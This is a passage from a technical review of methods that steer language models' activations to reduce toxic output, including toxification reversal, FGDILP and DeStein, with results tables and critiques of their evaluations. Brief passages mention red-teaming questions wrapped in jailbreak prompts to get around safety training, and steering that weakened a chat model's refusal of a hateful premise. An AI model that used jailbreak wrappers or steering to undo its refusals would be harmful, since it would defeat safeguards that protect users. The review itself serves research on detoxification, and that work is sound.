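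| Self-debiasing | More fluent | 38.8% | 46.5% | 14.7% |
| Self-debiasing | More coherent | 52.7% | 28.7% | 18.6% |

The test is small. Three raters judging 50 pairs should give 150 judgments per rival method, but the percentages fit totals of 123, 117 and 129, so the raters probably judged only 41, 39 and 43 pairs. Most of those judgments were ties on toxicity. Against DExperts, 22 judgments favored toxification reversal and 11 favored DExperts. If the two methods were equally toxic, a split at least this uneven would occur about 8% of the time, assuming the three judgments on each pair were independent. They are not, and roughly adjusting for this raises the figure to about 17%. After the same adjustment, the splits against DAPT (33 to 12) and self-debiasing (33 to 13) would still be unlikely if the methods were equally toxic.

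A test this size would also miss many real differences. If raters preferred one method in 65% of the cases where they had a preference, 33 judgments would give a statistically significant result only about a third of the time. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, simulated human evaluations that use rating scales and found that even three raters and 100 items are typically too few unless the difference is large. They also warn that when a small study does find a significant difference, it tends to exaggerate it, so the ratio of nearly three to one against DAPT probably overstates the method's advantage.

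The raters agreed only weakly, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.244, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. If verdicts were distributed as they were for toxicity against DExperts, two raters would give the same answer about 67% of the time, compared with 56% by chance. Short continuations may be part of the reason. Welbl and colleagues found that 20 tokens can be too little context for a judgment, and they gave their own raters longer texts. They also picked more continuations with high toxicity scores, then reweighted the results. Random pairs waste most of the raters' effort because usually neither text is toxic.

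DAPT's perplexity on non-toxic prompts was about 50% higher than toxification reversal's, but the raters split almost evenly on which method's text was more fluent. They clearly preferred toxification reversal to self-debiasing on both fluency and coherence. Crowdworkers in Schick and colleagues' earlier study saw no loss of fluency from self-debiasing, but that study compared it with plain GPT-2 and used different prefixes.

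### Which parts of the method matter

To find out where the correction works, Leong and colleagues switched it off in some layers and measured expected maximum toxicity again. They removed it from the bottom layers upwards, from the top layers downwards, and from blocks of four layers at a time. Without corrections in the bottom 16 of the 36 layers, the method worked almost as well. Corrections in the lower layers alone achieved little. Removing them from the upper-middle layers made toxicity rise sharply. (The paper has it that the metric "decreases remarkably" here, which must be a slip.)

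Despite this result, the lower layers may still contribute to toxicity. The differences come from uncorrected runs, so the upper layers may subtract again what the lower layers have already removed, which would make the earlier corrections redundant.

The researchers also measured how well each head's average scaling factors correlated with the drop in toxicity across 1,000 non-toxic prompts. The size factor correlated best in the upper-middle layers, while the similarity factor correlated well only in scattered heads. These correlations are hard to interpret because a prompt that would have produced clean text anyway leaves no toxicity to remove. A head's factor could therefore correlate with the drop just because the head reacts more strongly to risky prompts.

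Tuning the exponents made little difference. Across all 32 combinations, expected maximum toxicity stayed between roughly 0.305 and 0.33, compared with 0.457 for plain GPT-2. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the basic subtraction with modest scaling, although nobody tested the subtraction with both exponents at zero.

Restoring the value vectors to their original length kept the text more fluent. With α at 0.8, perplexity stayed below about 14.5 with this step and reached about 18 without it. Toxicity also fell further without it, to about 0.285, so the step weakens detoxification somewhat.

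The positive prefix also improves fluency but makes detoxification slightly less effective. Removing it without changing the exponents lowered toxicity probability from 17.5% to 15.2%. Leong and colleagues came close to that with the prefix in place, at 15.8%, by raising the exponents to 0.6 and 1.0. Perplexity was then 13.74, compared with 15.76 without the prefix, which cuts the increase over plain GPT-2 by almost half.

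### Violent verbs, layer by layer

Leong and colleagues traced the correction through the network for one prompt, "Put your hand in my face and I'm going to", which GPT-2 Large tends to finish with a threat. They picked 14 violent or obscene verbs, including "slap", "kill" and "punch", from the model's most likely next words and tracked their probability with the logit lens. This technique takes the residual stream at an intermediate layer and applies the matrix and softmax that normally come only after the last layer, which gives the prediction the model would make if it stopped there.

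In the plain model, the verbs' combined probability rose to nearly 100% around layer 24, almost all of it from "kill", then fell to just over 20% at the output. With toxification reversal, the combined probability stayed very low and was close to zero from about layer 16, around the depth where the correction starts to matter in the ablations.

The intermediate figures need some caution. *PatchLens* (2026) explains that later layers may overwrite a word that ranks first partway through, as evidently happened to much of the probability of "kill". The method also assumes that middle layers store information in the format the output matrix decodes. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the method works reasonably well for GPT-2 but poorly for several other models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that the logit lens shows correlations,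 not causes. The ablations provide some causal evidence because they switch the corrections off.

The choice of example is a bigger problem. Leong and colleagues chose a prompt that went wrong and then chose the verbs that plain GPT-2 favoured, so almost any large disturbance of the model would have lowered those verbs' total probability. The sampled text is more convincing. Most of plain GPT-2's continuations were obscene or contained threats to kick, kill or slap someone. The steered model's continuations included offers to "tell you something that nobody else knows" and to "hug you", which are fluent and harmless but hardly fit a prompt about a hand in the face. One steered continuation includes "I'm kind and friendly, too", which resembles the positive prefix and may have come from it.

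Another sample shows that the score can fall while the content stays much the same. For a prompt about a man who chants a racist slogan "before threatening to", the plain model wrote a threat containing a swear word partly masked with asterisks. The steered model kept the threat to knock someone out but replaced the swearing with "[expletive]".

### Speed and memory

On a single Nvidia 3090 graphics card, toxification reversal took 828 milliseconds per sample and DExperts took 943. Skipping the bottom 16 layers reduced toxification reversal's time to 756 milliseconds. Leong and colleagues did not time plain GPT-2, so their results do not show how much time the method adds. Li and colleagues, using a newer card, found that toxification reversal took 73% longer than the plain model and DExperts took 246% longer. DExperts therefore took twice as long as toxification reversal, a much larger gap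 than in Leong and colleagues' 2023 measurements. Differences in code or batching could explain the discrepancy.

Both comparisons use DExperts with two full-sized helper models. Liu and colleagues had already tried helpers of 124 million parameters each, which reduces the total from 2,322 million parameters to about 1,020 million. Toxicity was no higher than with the large helpers, and generation took about twice as long as with plain GPT-2 instead of three and a half times, but perplexity was higher, at 38 instead of 32. Toxification reversal therefore has a real advantage in speed and memory over the strongest version of DExperts, but a fairly slim one over the smallest. Unlike either version, it needs no labelled comments or training.

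### Longer texts, other tasks and newer models

Every result above concerns continuations of at most 20 tokens. The method applies its correction again at each token, and nobody checked whether small distortions accumulate over a page of text. Welbl and colleagues point out that a fixed cut-off also creates scoring errors, because it can cut a longer word down to "ass". They got broadly similar results when they automatically scored longer samples, but they were testing other methods.

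Leong and colleagues also did not measure whether the steered model could still answer questions or summarize a document. Since then, evaluations have changed more in testing such abilities than in the length of the text they sample. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) still samples 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens, but it also reports accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning.

GPT-2 Large was already old and small in 2023, and Li and colleagues later found that text generated with the method lost much of its fluency on models of about 7 billion parameters. The original experiments did not test any instruction-tuned models, so they do not show whether safety training can reverse the effect of the negative prefix.

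## Prefixes that the model generates for each prompt

Toxification reversal puts the same adjectives in front of every prompt, even though sentences about a noisy neighbour and about refugees can lead to different kinds of abuse. In 2024, Yi and colleagues replaced the two fixed prefixes with texts that the model writes for each prompt. Their method, FGDILP (fine-grained detoxification via instance-level prefixes), made GPT-2 Large less toxic than toxification reversal did, but its perplexity was about 50% higher and it needs far more computation.

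### How the model writes and sorts its prefixes

FGDILP prepares its prefixes before generation starts.

1. The model samples several continuations of the prompt.
2. The model reads each continuation followed by a question such as "Does the above text contain a threat?" There are six questions, covering general toxicity, sexually explicit language, threats, attacks on identity, profanity and insults.
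3. For each kind of toxicity, the continuation with the strongest "yes" becomes a negative prefix. The continuation with the weakest "yes" for general toxicity becomes the positive prefix.

The questions come from Schick and colleagues' work on self-diagnosis. The score for a continuation $x$ and a kind of toxicity $y$ compares the probabilities of just two possible next words:

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{p(\text{Yes})}{p(\text{Yes}) + p(\text{No})}$$

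If "Yes" has a probability of 0.03 and "No" has 0.01, the score is 0.75, even though neither word is likely.

The model then runs the prompt once after each of the seven prefixes and once without a prefix. FGDILP subtracts the positive run's value vectors from those of each negative run, which gives six difference vectors per layer. It merges these into one vector, scales it much as toxification reversal does, and subtracts it from the value vectors of the run without a prefix.

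Generated prefixes could catch abuse that a fixed list of adjectives misses. For example, a model that had learned a hate group's number code might use it in one of the samples. That sample could then serve as a negative prefix, but only if the model rated it as toxic.

GPT-2 Large may not do this well. Yi and colleagues report that its answers about continuations of toxic prompts were 88% to 98% accurate, depending on the kind of toxicity. But most continuations contain no threat, for example, so a model that always answered "no" would also be right nearly every time. The correlations are low, ranging from 0.01 for profanity to 0.18 for insults, so the profanity prefix may be close to a random pick.

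The subtraction also cancels less than it does in toxification reversal, where the two fixed prefixes have the same opening and differ mainly in their adjectives. Two sampled continuations can differ in topic, style and length too, and the difference vector includes these as well. If none of the samples contains a threat, the method still subtracts the influence of the "worst" one, even though it is harmless.

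### Merging six difference vectors

Different kinds of abuse can push the same entry of a value vector in opposite directions. Yi and colleagues found more of these conflicts in the upper layers, and more in Llama-2-7B than in GPT-2 Large. Averaging the vectors would make conflicting entries cancel out, so they instead merged the vectors in three steps, inspired by work that combines fine-tuned models by arithmetic on their weights.

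1. Keep the largest entries of each vector, ignoring their signs, and set the rest to zero. Keeping the top 20% worked well for GPT-2 Large, and the top 30% worked best for Llama-2-7B.
2. At each position, add up what remains. The sign of the total becomes the sign of the merged entry.
3. Among the entries with that sign, take the one furthest from zero.

(The published formula for the third step is a plain maximum, which would pick the negative entry *closest* to zero. The description of the merged vectors suggests that this is a slip.)

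Here is an example with two vectors of five entries, keeping the largest three of each.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat vector | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Insult vector | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.7 | 0.2 |
| Threat vector, largest three | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Insult vector, largest three | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | −0.7 | 0 |
| Total | 1.3 | −0.2 | 0.3 | −0.7 | 0 |
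| Merged vector | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0.3 | −0.7 | 0 |
| Average of the original vectors | 0.65 | −0.1 | 0.1 | −0.3 | 0.2 |

The two vectors' entries at position 2 have opposite signs. The threat vector's entry is larger in magnitude, so the merged vector keeps its value of −0.6, whereas averaging gives −0.1. The entries at position 5 are equal, but the first step discards both because they are small.

The merged vector has a length of 1.26, compared with 0.76 for the average of the six vectors, so merging strengthens the correction as well as changing its direction. On toxic prompts, Yi and colleagues measured a toxicity probability of 52.2% with merging, 55.1% with the average and 24.9% with the sum. The sum points in the same direction as the average but is six times as long, so greater length alone cut toxicity by more than half. Perplexity reached 120 with the sum, against 23.2 with merging.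 The three-point advantage of merging over averaging could also come from greater length, since the researchers did not compare vectors of equal length.

On GPT-2 Large, leaving out any one of the steps raised toxicity probability by less than two percentage points, but on Llama-2-7B, leaving out the third step raised it from 52.0% to 61.7%.

Sorting the samples by kind of toxicity barely helped either. The six most toxic continuations, whatever their kind, gave 52.5%, and even six random ones gave 58.0%, compared with 91.0% for the plain model on the same prompts. The small effect of selection is fortunate because GPT-2 Large's labels correlate poorly with the reference scores. Variety still seems useful, because Yi and colleagues found that prefixes of only one kind worked less well on Llama-2-7B. Cho, Kim and Ko (2025) also argue in *DAPI* that a single vector has trouble removing some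 kinds of toxicity. They use a separate vector for each category, obtained from linear probes (simple classifiers trained on a model's activations).

### Lower toxicity, higher perplexity

The main test repeats the setup of Leong and colleagues. The preprint lists 7,785 toxic prompts and 2,122 non-toxic ones, but these numbers are almost certainly swapped, since the original study has them the other way round.

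| GPT-2 Large | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic prompts, plain model | 0.762 | 85.8% | 12.98 | 0.82 |
| Toxic prompts, toxification reversal | 0.607 | 62.6% | 15.18 | 0.83 |
| Toxic prompts, FGDILP | 0.526 | 51.9% | 22.91 | 0.74 |
| Non-toxic prompts, plain model | 0.461 | 38.9% | 12.01 | 0.81 |
| Non-toxic prompts, toxification reversal | 0.329 | 17.5% | 14.10 | 0.82 |
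| Non-toxic prompts, FGDILP | 0.308 | 15.4% | 21.98 | 0.72 |

FGDILP clearly leads toxification reversal on toxic prompts. On non-toxic prompts it leads by only two points, and perplexity rises just as much. DExperts does better on both measures, with a toxicity probability of 45.6% and a perplexity of 14.84 on toxic prompts.

Yi and colleagues describe the loss of fluency and diversity as slight, which is hard to reconcile with a perplexity 76% higher than the plain model's. Part of the increase may arise because FGDILP's formulas do not restore the corrected vectors to their original length. Leong and colleagues did this to keep the vectors close to what the output matrix normally receives.

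Human raters, however, found FGDILP's text more fluent than toxification reversal's. Yi and colleagues recruited three students to compare the methods on 50 prompts, with three continuations from each method. They asked which text was "more cohesive and easy to follow", whereas Leong and colleagues had asked which was better formed and more natural. Yi and colleagues' definition of fluency may explain some of the disagreement, because a text can be easy to follow and still contain words to which GPT-2 XL assigns a low probability.

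A few very bad texts can also distort an average perplexity. If 98 of 100 texts had a perplexity of 15 and the other two had 400, the average would be 22.7, which is close to FGDILP's figure. Raters reading a small sample would still mostly see good text. Badly garbled output does occur, and one published sample from a Llama model steered with FGDILP includes the non-word "eviden-comonposed".

### Replies that are toxic only in context

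A reply can be toxic without containing an offensive word. In *FFT*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2023) give the example of a model that answers "Yes, it's common sense" when asked whether disabled people are burdens on the world. They took 526 questions from a red-teaming collection, a set of inputs meant to provoke harmful answers, and wrapped each one in a jailbreak prompt designed to get around a model's safety training. GPT-4 then judged whether each reply would help spread toxic opinions. All nine models did worse on this measure than when Perspective scored the reply alone.

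Yi and colleagues used the same 526 questions but replaced GPT-4 with Llama Guard. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023, *Llama Guard*) trained this version of Llama-2-7B to label conversations "safe" or "unsafe". It reads the question and the reply together. In one illustration, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the reply is "Go to the zoo, steal one." The correct label is unsafe, because the reply encourages a crime.

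Llama Guard classifies replies as safe or unsafe, which differs from measuring toxicity in the usual sense. For example, it could label a rude reply safe and a polite reply about shoplifting unsafe. Its categories include weapons, drugs, self-harm and sexual content. In its labelled data, 58% of the unsafe replies concern criminal planning and only 26% concern violence and hate.

The test covered three models with 7 billion parameters each. Llama-2 is a base model, Vicuna is fine-tuned to follow instructions, and Llama-2-chat is also trained on human preferences. Toxicity probability still describes the worst of 25 replies, while the Llama Guard figure is an average over all replies, so the two columns are not comparable.

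| Model and method | Toxicity probability, reply alone | Replies unsafe in context (Llama Guard) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, plain | 71.2% | 58.4% | 8.31 |
| Llama-2, toxification reversal | 43.3% | 53.8% | 10.47 |
| Llama-2, FGDILP | 31.0% | 52.9% | 25.75 |
| Vicuna, plain | 51.1% | 50.2% | 11.68 |
| Vicuna, toxification reversal | 10.0% | 35.0% | 14.81 |
| Vicuna, FGDILP | 4.1% | 33.5% | 33.54 |
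| Llama-2-chat, plain | 32.1% | 27.6% | 4.10 |
| Llama-2-chat, toxification reversal | 20.2% | 32.4% | 6.58 |
| Llama-2-chat, FGDILP | 10.0% | 28.8% | 12.05 |

The 2023 experiments did not settle whether safety training reverses the effect of a negative prefix. Here, toxification reversal still made Llama-2-chat's replies less toxic when the replies were scored alone.

The benefits were smaller and less consistent when replies were judged in context. FGDILP and toxification reversal both cut Vicuna's share of unsafe replies by about a third, but they reduced Llama-2's by less than a tenth and slightly increased Llama-2-chat's. FGDILP was at most 3.6 points better than toxification reversal, with roughly double the perplexity. Self-debiasing did best on Vicuna, with 28.8% of replies unsafe, but its perplexity of 175 suggests that much of the text was barely readable.

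Yi and colleagues suspect that Llama Guard reacts to the style of Llama-2-chat's replies as well as their meaning. Steering may also disrupt refusals. When asked why it thought Muslims were unacceptable, Llama-2-chat without steering declined to take part in discussions that promote hate. With FGDILP, the reply was a question about whether something in the user's past had led them to believe that Muslims were "not compatible with modern society". The steered reply contains no insult, but it engages with a premise that the unsteered model had rejected. Self-debiasing and Goodtriever, which retrieves toxic and clean passages from a database, also raised the share of unsafe replies on this model, so a problem specific to FGDILP cannot be the whole explanation.

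Poor self-diagnosis may add to the problem. Llama-2-chat's classifications of general toxicity matched Llama Guard's only 37% of the time, compared with 59% for Llama-2 and 71% for Vicuna. FGDILP could easily have used the wrong prefixes for Llama-2-chat as a result.

### The cost per prompt and per token

FGDILP processes eight sequences for every generated token: six with negative prefixes, one with the positive prefix and one without a prefix. Toxification reversal processes three. FGDILP must also sample and label its prefixes for every new prompt. Yi and colleagues do not state how many continuations they sample, so the estimate below assumes 25, the number they use for evaluation. It also assumes a 12-token prompt, 20-token samples and about 40 tokens in total for each self-diagnosis question and the text it refers to.

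| Tokens the model must process | Plain model | Toxification reversal | FGDILP |
|---|---|---|---|
| For one 20-token reply | 32 | about 130 | about 6,900 |
| For one 500-token reply | 512 | about 1,600 | about 10,700 |

Preparation takes about 6,500 tokens, which is almost all of the work for a short reply. Of these, 6,000 come from asking six questions about each of 25 samples. With ten samples, preparation would take about 2,600 tokens. The delay can grow less than the token count because a graphics card can process the samples in parallel, and then the questions. With enough spare capacity, a 20-token reply would take a little over twice as many sequential steps as with the plain model. Preparation also adds less work per continuation when the model writes many continuations of one prompt, as in the benchmark, than when every user sends a different prompt.

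According to the preprint's abstract, FGDILP works "without additional cost". The abstract of the journal version, *Fine-grained detoxification framework via instance-level prefixes for large language models* (Yi, Wang and colleagues, 2025), limits this claim to training costs. It makes the same claims about toxicity, fluency and diversity, and gives no new figures.

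## Steering vectors computed before generation in DeStein

DeStein, which Li and colleagues presented in 2024, computes one vector per attention head from a few dozen example texts and adds the same vectors for every prompt, whereas toxification reversal and FGDILP compute a new direction at every token. In Li and colleagues' tests, DeStein reduced GPT-2 Large's toxicity more than toxification reversal did and added much less running time. They also found that toxification reversal ruined the fluency of larger models, but they ran it at far higher strengths than Leong and colleagues had chosen.

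### Vectors from contrasting prompts

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, described one of the simplest offline methods, activation addition. It needs a single pair of opposed prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". The model runs each prompt once, and the method records the residual stream at one layer, usually near the middle, and takes the difference. When a user's prompt arrives, the method multiplies this difference by a strength $c$ and adds it to the residual stream at the start of the prompt:

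$$h^{\text{new}} = h + c\,(h_+ - h_-)$$

The model continued "I hate you because" with an insult when unsteered, but with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever" when the vector was added. Contrasting "Love" with a blank prompt did not work, which fits the finding that toxification reversal works better with two opposed prefixes than with one.

A "weddings" vector lowered GPT-2 XL's perplexity on sentences about weddings by 12.5%, slightly more than the 11% reduction from putting the word "weddings" in front of each sentence. On unrelated sentences, the vector barely changed perplexity, while the word raised it by 13%.

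Turner and colleagues tested whether the love-hate vector reduces toxicity on 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. The average toxicity score fell from 0.134 to 0.112 on OPT, a 6.7-billion-parameter model from Meta, while perplexity rose from 8.9 to 13.8. On Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, toxicity fell only from 0.114 to 0.108, and perplexity rose from 6.3 to 6.7. These toxicity scores are plain averages, so they are much lower than expected maximum toxicity. Turner and colleagues also report outperforming several other methods, but they took those methods' figures from studies that sampled from the model's whole distribution. They sampled only from the most likely 30%, which leaves out most of the rare words that can make a text toxic.

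A vector computed from one pair of prompts also includes differences between them that are unrelated to the target behaviour. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) therefore averaged over hundreds of pairs in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. Both prompts in a pair contain the same multiple-choice question, but one has the letter of an answer that shows the behaviour and the other has the letter of the opposite answer. Contrastive activation addition takes the difference between the two prompts' residual stream activations at the answer letter, averages it over all the questions and adds the result at every token after the user's prompt.

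The tests covered seven behaviours, including refusal, flattery and hallucination, but not toxicity. Steering barely reduced general knowledge, although large multipliers made the text visibly worse. DeStein takes its averaging from this line of work and steers the same activations as toxification reversal, the value vectors of the attention heads.

### How DeStein builds its vectors

For GPT-2 Large, the preparation goes as follows.

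1. The model writes 10,000 texts without any prompt. Perspective scores them, and the method keeps the 500 most toxic.
2. GPT-4 rephrases each of these politely while keeping its meaning.
3. A filter keeps the pairs whose two texts are about equally likely. A large gap in likelihood could mean that the texts differ in fluency or coherence as well as toxicity.
4. Each toxic text gets a cue in front of it that announces toxicity, and each clean text gets one that announces the opposite. The cues resemble the two prefixes of toxification reversal.
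5. The model reads 20 pairs picked at random. For every head, the method subtracts the value vector for the toxic text from the one for the clean text, then averages over the pairs.
6. For every head, a small linear classifier, or probe, learns to tell toxic texts from clean ones by the head's output. Four fifths of the texts serve for training and the rest for measuring its accuracy.

Write $z$ for a head's average difference, $a$ for its probe's accuracy and $\alpha$ for the overall strength, which is 0.38 for GPT-2 Large. During generation, the head's output $h$ becomes

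$$h^{\text{new}} = h + a\,\alpha\,z, \qquad z = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(h(\text{clean}_i) - h(\text{toxic}_i)\right)$$

The vector $z$ points away from toxic text, so DeStein adds where toxification reversal subtracts.

Suppose a head has two numbers and the method uses two pairs.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First pair | (0.2, 0.5) − (0.8, 0.3) | (−0.6, 0.2) |
| Second pair | (0.4, 0.1) − (0.8, 0.3) | (−0.4, −0.2) |
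| Average | | (−0.5, 0) |
| Scaled, with a probe accuracy of 0.9 | 0.9 × 0.38 × (−0.5, 0) | (−0.17, 0) |
| A prompt with output (0.8, 0.6) | (0.8, 0.6) + (−0.17, 0) | (0.63, 0.6) |
| A prompt with output (−0.2, 0.9) | (−0.2, 0.9) + (−0.17, 0) | (−0.37, 0.9) |

The second number changes in opposite directions in the two pairs, so the changes cancel, as differences in topic or wording would. The last row shows a drawback of using a fixed vector. DeStein shifts that head as much as the other, even though it was already on the non-toxic side. DeStein also doesn't restore the activation vector's original length.

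GPT-2 Large needs 46,080 stored numbers, or 180 kilobytes. Toxification reversal computes that many afresh for each token.

Li and colleagues call their method "offline activation editing" because it computes its vectors before generation. The method leaves the model's weights unchanged, and a program still has to intercept the heads' outputs and add the vectors at every step of generation.

The DeStein paper also describes its method as working without fine-tuning or auxiliary models. That is fair for generation, but the preparation relies on Perspective, GPT-4 and 720 trained probes. Perspective is closing at the end of December 2026, so anyone who wants to build new vectors this way after that will need another scorer.

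### Results on GPT-2 Large

The main test used 5,000 toxic and 5,000 non-toxic prompts, and GPT-2 XL scored the perplexity.

| Method | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Distinct-2 | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.557 | 56.7% | 27.3 | 0.856 | |
| Toxification reversal | 0.360 | 23.5% | 40.7 | 0.868 | 73% |
| DExperts | 0.270 | 8.9% | 74.4 | 0.849 | 246% |
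| DeStein | 0.203 | 6.1% | 37.8 | 0.860 | 14% |

Of the three methods, DeStein produces the least toxic text and loses the least fluency. Its 46,080 additions are negligible in a model with 774 million parameters, so most of the 14% overhead probably comes from interrupting the model at each layer to insert them.

The toxicity figures may slightly overstate how much DeStein reduces toxicity. Li and colleagues used Perspective both to select the 500 texts that define DeStein's direction and to score its output, so the vectors may steer away from whatever Perspective rates as toxic, including harmless text that it rates wrongly. Leong and colleagues, whose own method does not learn from a scorer, suspected the same problem in DExperts and GeDi. Li and colleagues had no human raters, who could have shown whether it occurred in DeStein.

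### How hard the rerun pushed toxification reversal

Li and colleagues ran toxification reversal themselves and list their settings in an appendix. For GPT-2 Large, they set its two exponents to 2 and 2.5. Leong and colleagues had chosen 0.4 and 0.6 and had searched no higher than 0.8 and 1.6. With Li and colleagues' exponents, the multiplier on the correction in the earlier worked example would rise from 1.5 to 6.5.

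According to the appendix, these values gave the best results observed, but it gives no search range and does not define "best". The changes between the two studies suggest that toxicity mattered more than fluency.

| Method and study | Cut in toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Rise in perplexity | Cut in toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxification reversal, Leong and colleagues | 54% | 16% | 26% | 16% |
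| Toxification reversal, Li and colleagues | 73% | 57% | 54% | 43% |
| DeStein, Li and colleagues | 96% | 39% | 87% | 39% |

The rerun made toxification reversal a much stronger detoxifier than its own designers had, at roughly three times the cost in perplexity. It is therefore a poor guide to how fluent the method is at its normal settings. (The appendix also mentions two setups, one starting from the original GPT-2 Large and the other from a checkpoint released by Liu and colleagues, but not which of them produced the published figures.)

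Other differences between the studies matter less. Li and colleagues rescored the prompts with a newer version of Perspective, which left 11,685 toxic ones in the whole dataset, about half the original number. They also used equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic prompts, while only a fifth of Leong and colleagues' prompts were toxic. Plain GPT-2 Large has a perplexity of 25 on non-toxic prompts in one study and 11 in the other, even though both used GPT-2 XL to score fluency. A sampling limit might explain the gap. Popular software for generating text considers only the 50 most likely tokens by default. Li and colleagues switched this limit off, while Leong and colleagues do not mention it.

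DeStein still looks better on GPT-2 Large after allowing for all this. It has lower toxicity and lower perplexity than even the strengthened rival. When Li and colleagues reduced DeStein's strength to 0.1 on a sample of 100 prompts, expected maximum toxicity was 0.426 and perplexity was 27.0, about the same perplexity as the plain model had in the main test. If those prompts resemble the full set, DeStein at this strength reduces toxicity by about a quarter with almost no loss of fluency. In the 2023 study, toxification reversal reduced toxicity by a similar amount but raised perplexity by 16%.

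### Models of about 7 billion parameters

Larger models are less likely to write toxic text without a prompt, so Li and colleagues collected examples by prompting them with toxic sentences from the ParaDetox dataset. They used 40 pairs and a steering strength of 0.3, and tested on 1,000 prompts of each kind. Each cell below gives toxicity probability, then perplexity.

| Model | Plain | Toxification reversal | DeStein |
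|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 55.0%, 17.7 | 31.8%, 84.0 | 17.0%, 29.2 |
| OPT-6.7B | 66.1%, 16.1 | 55.4%, 75.0 | 38.2%, 33.3 |
| MPT-7B | 50.0%, 14.0 | 25.0%, 84.7 | 15.7%, 17.7 |

DeStein's results vary a good deal between models. On MPT, an open model from MosaicML, it cut toxicity probability by two thirds and raised perplexity by about a quarter. On OPT, it doubled perplexity, and 66% of the toxic prompts still led to toxic text.

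Toxification reversal did far worse, and Li and colleagues conclude that a method tailored to small models adapts poorly to large ones. But the exponents in this test were 2 and 1.5, still well above the original values. When Yi and colleagues ran toxification reversal on Llama-2-7B, toxicity probability fell by 39%, close to the 42% in this table, but perplexity rose by only 26% instead of almost fivefold. The two tests are not strictly comparable because Yi and colleagues used red-teaming questions as prompts. Even so, their results make it hard to blame the model's size for the collapse in fluency.

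There are signs of carelessness with this baseline too. The paper prints sample continuations of a death threat, and the one for toxification reversal on OPT includes the words "None of that nervousconfrontational: She's AWFUL". The sample for MPT is identical and has the same toxicity score, 0.444. Two different models would hardly produce the same garbled sentence, so at least one label must be wrong. A breakdown by type of prompt omits toxification reversal on MPT. It also shows the method making OPT slightly more toxic on non-toxic prompts, with a toxicity probability of 43.5% against 42.2% for the plain model.

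The rerun is good evidence that toxification reversal can destroy fluency on a 7-billion-parameter model when applied too strongly, but weak evidence that the method cannot work on a model of that size.

### Which parts of DeStein matter

Li and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the method one at a time, using 50 toxic and 50 non-toxic prompts with GPT-2 Large.

| Version | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
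|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.203 | 4% | 39.4 |
| Pairs from ParaDetox instead of the model's own texts | 0.327 | 19% | 32.1 |
| Pairs with unmatched texts | 0.216 | 7% | 41.6 |
| Same weight for every head | 0.207 | 4% | 39.4 |
| Steering the MLP blocks instead of attention | 0.404 | 26% | 148.1 |
| Steering both | 0.249 | 6% | 59.8 |

With 100 prompts, one percentage point of toxicity probability is a single prompt, so only large differences mean much. Changing the source of the texts produced one of these large differences. A model's own toxic text seems to give a better estimate of its toxic direction than text written by people, although some of the gain may come from using Perspective to help select the model's text.

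Matching the texts hardly helped, probably because the average of the differences between pairs equals the difference between the two averages, so the result doesn't depend on which clean text is paired with which toxic one. Matching can only help by keeping the topics of the two groups similar. The number of pairs mattered little beyond ten. Expected maximum toxicity was 0.307 with five pairs, 0.209 with ten and 0.213 with sixty.

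The probes contributed almost nothing, although "head-wise activation fusion" is in the paper's title. A probe that guesses at random is right half the time, so a head that carries no information about toxicity still gets half the weight of a perfect one. When Li and colleagues steered only the half of the heads with the lowest probe accuracy, expected maximum toxicity was 0.315, compared with 0.262 for the half with the highest. Probe accuracy therefore partly indicates where steering works, but steering the low-scoring heads still produces much of the reduction in toxicity.

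The formula is also in some doubt. In the first version of the paper, Li and colleagues multiplied the vector by $1 + a$ instead of $a$, which makes the push two to three times as strong. Both versions report the same strength of 0.38 and identical results for GPT-2 Large, so one of the two formulas cannot have produced those results. It is therefore safer to tune the strength from scratch when reimplementing DeStein.

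The result for MLP blocks agrees with Yi and colleagues' finding that attention is the better place to steer. It has the same weakness as their finding, because the DeStein paper does not mention choosing a new steering strength for the MLP blocks.

### Language models as judges, and the cost in knowledge

In place of human raters, Li and colleagues asked GPT-4 and Google's Gemini to compare continuations of 100 prompts.

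| DeStein against | Judge | DeStein better | Tie | Rival better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DExperts, on GPT-2 Large | GPT-4 | 79% | 0% | 21% |
| DExperts, on GPT-2 Large | Gemini | 63% | 16% | 21% |
| Toxification reversal, on Llama-2-7B | GPT-4 | 71% | 0% | 29% |
| Toxification reversal, on Llama-2-7B | Gemini | 63% | 14% | 23% |

The margins are too wide to be chance, but the design favours DeStein. Its text always comes first in the published template, and language models used as judges often prefer one position over the other. GPT-4 also wrote the polite paraphrases that define DeStein's direction and may prefer text that resembles them. The paper takes the results as evidence of both lower toxicity and better fluency, but the template collects only one overall verdict, so the results cannot separate the two.

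Li and colleagues tested how steering affects a model's other abilities, which the earlier studies of toxification reversal and FGDILP had not done. On MMLU, the broad test of knowledge and reasoning, DeStein lowered Llama-2-13B's accuracy from 0.557 to 0.530. The loss was largest in the social sciences (0.634 to 0.598) and smallest in science and engineering (0.443 to 0.430). Random guessing scores 0.25, so the overall drop was about 9% of the model's margin over guessing.

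Li and colleagues describe this drop in accuracy as maintaining the model's abilities. The drop is modest, but it is real given that the full test has about 14,000 questions, and it would affect every user on every question, however harmless. Further training on clean text, with a technique that updates only a small set of added parameters, also lowered accuracy to 0.530. It left toxicity probability at 44%, compared with 19% for DeStein and 56% for the plain model.

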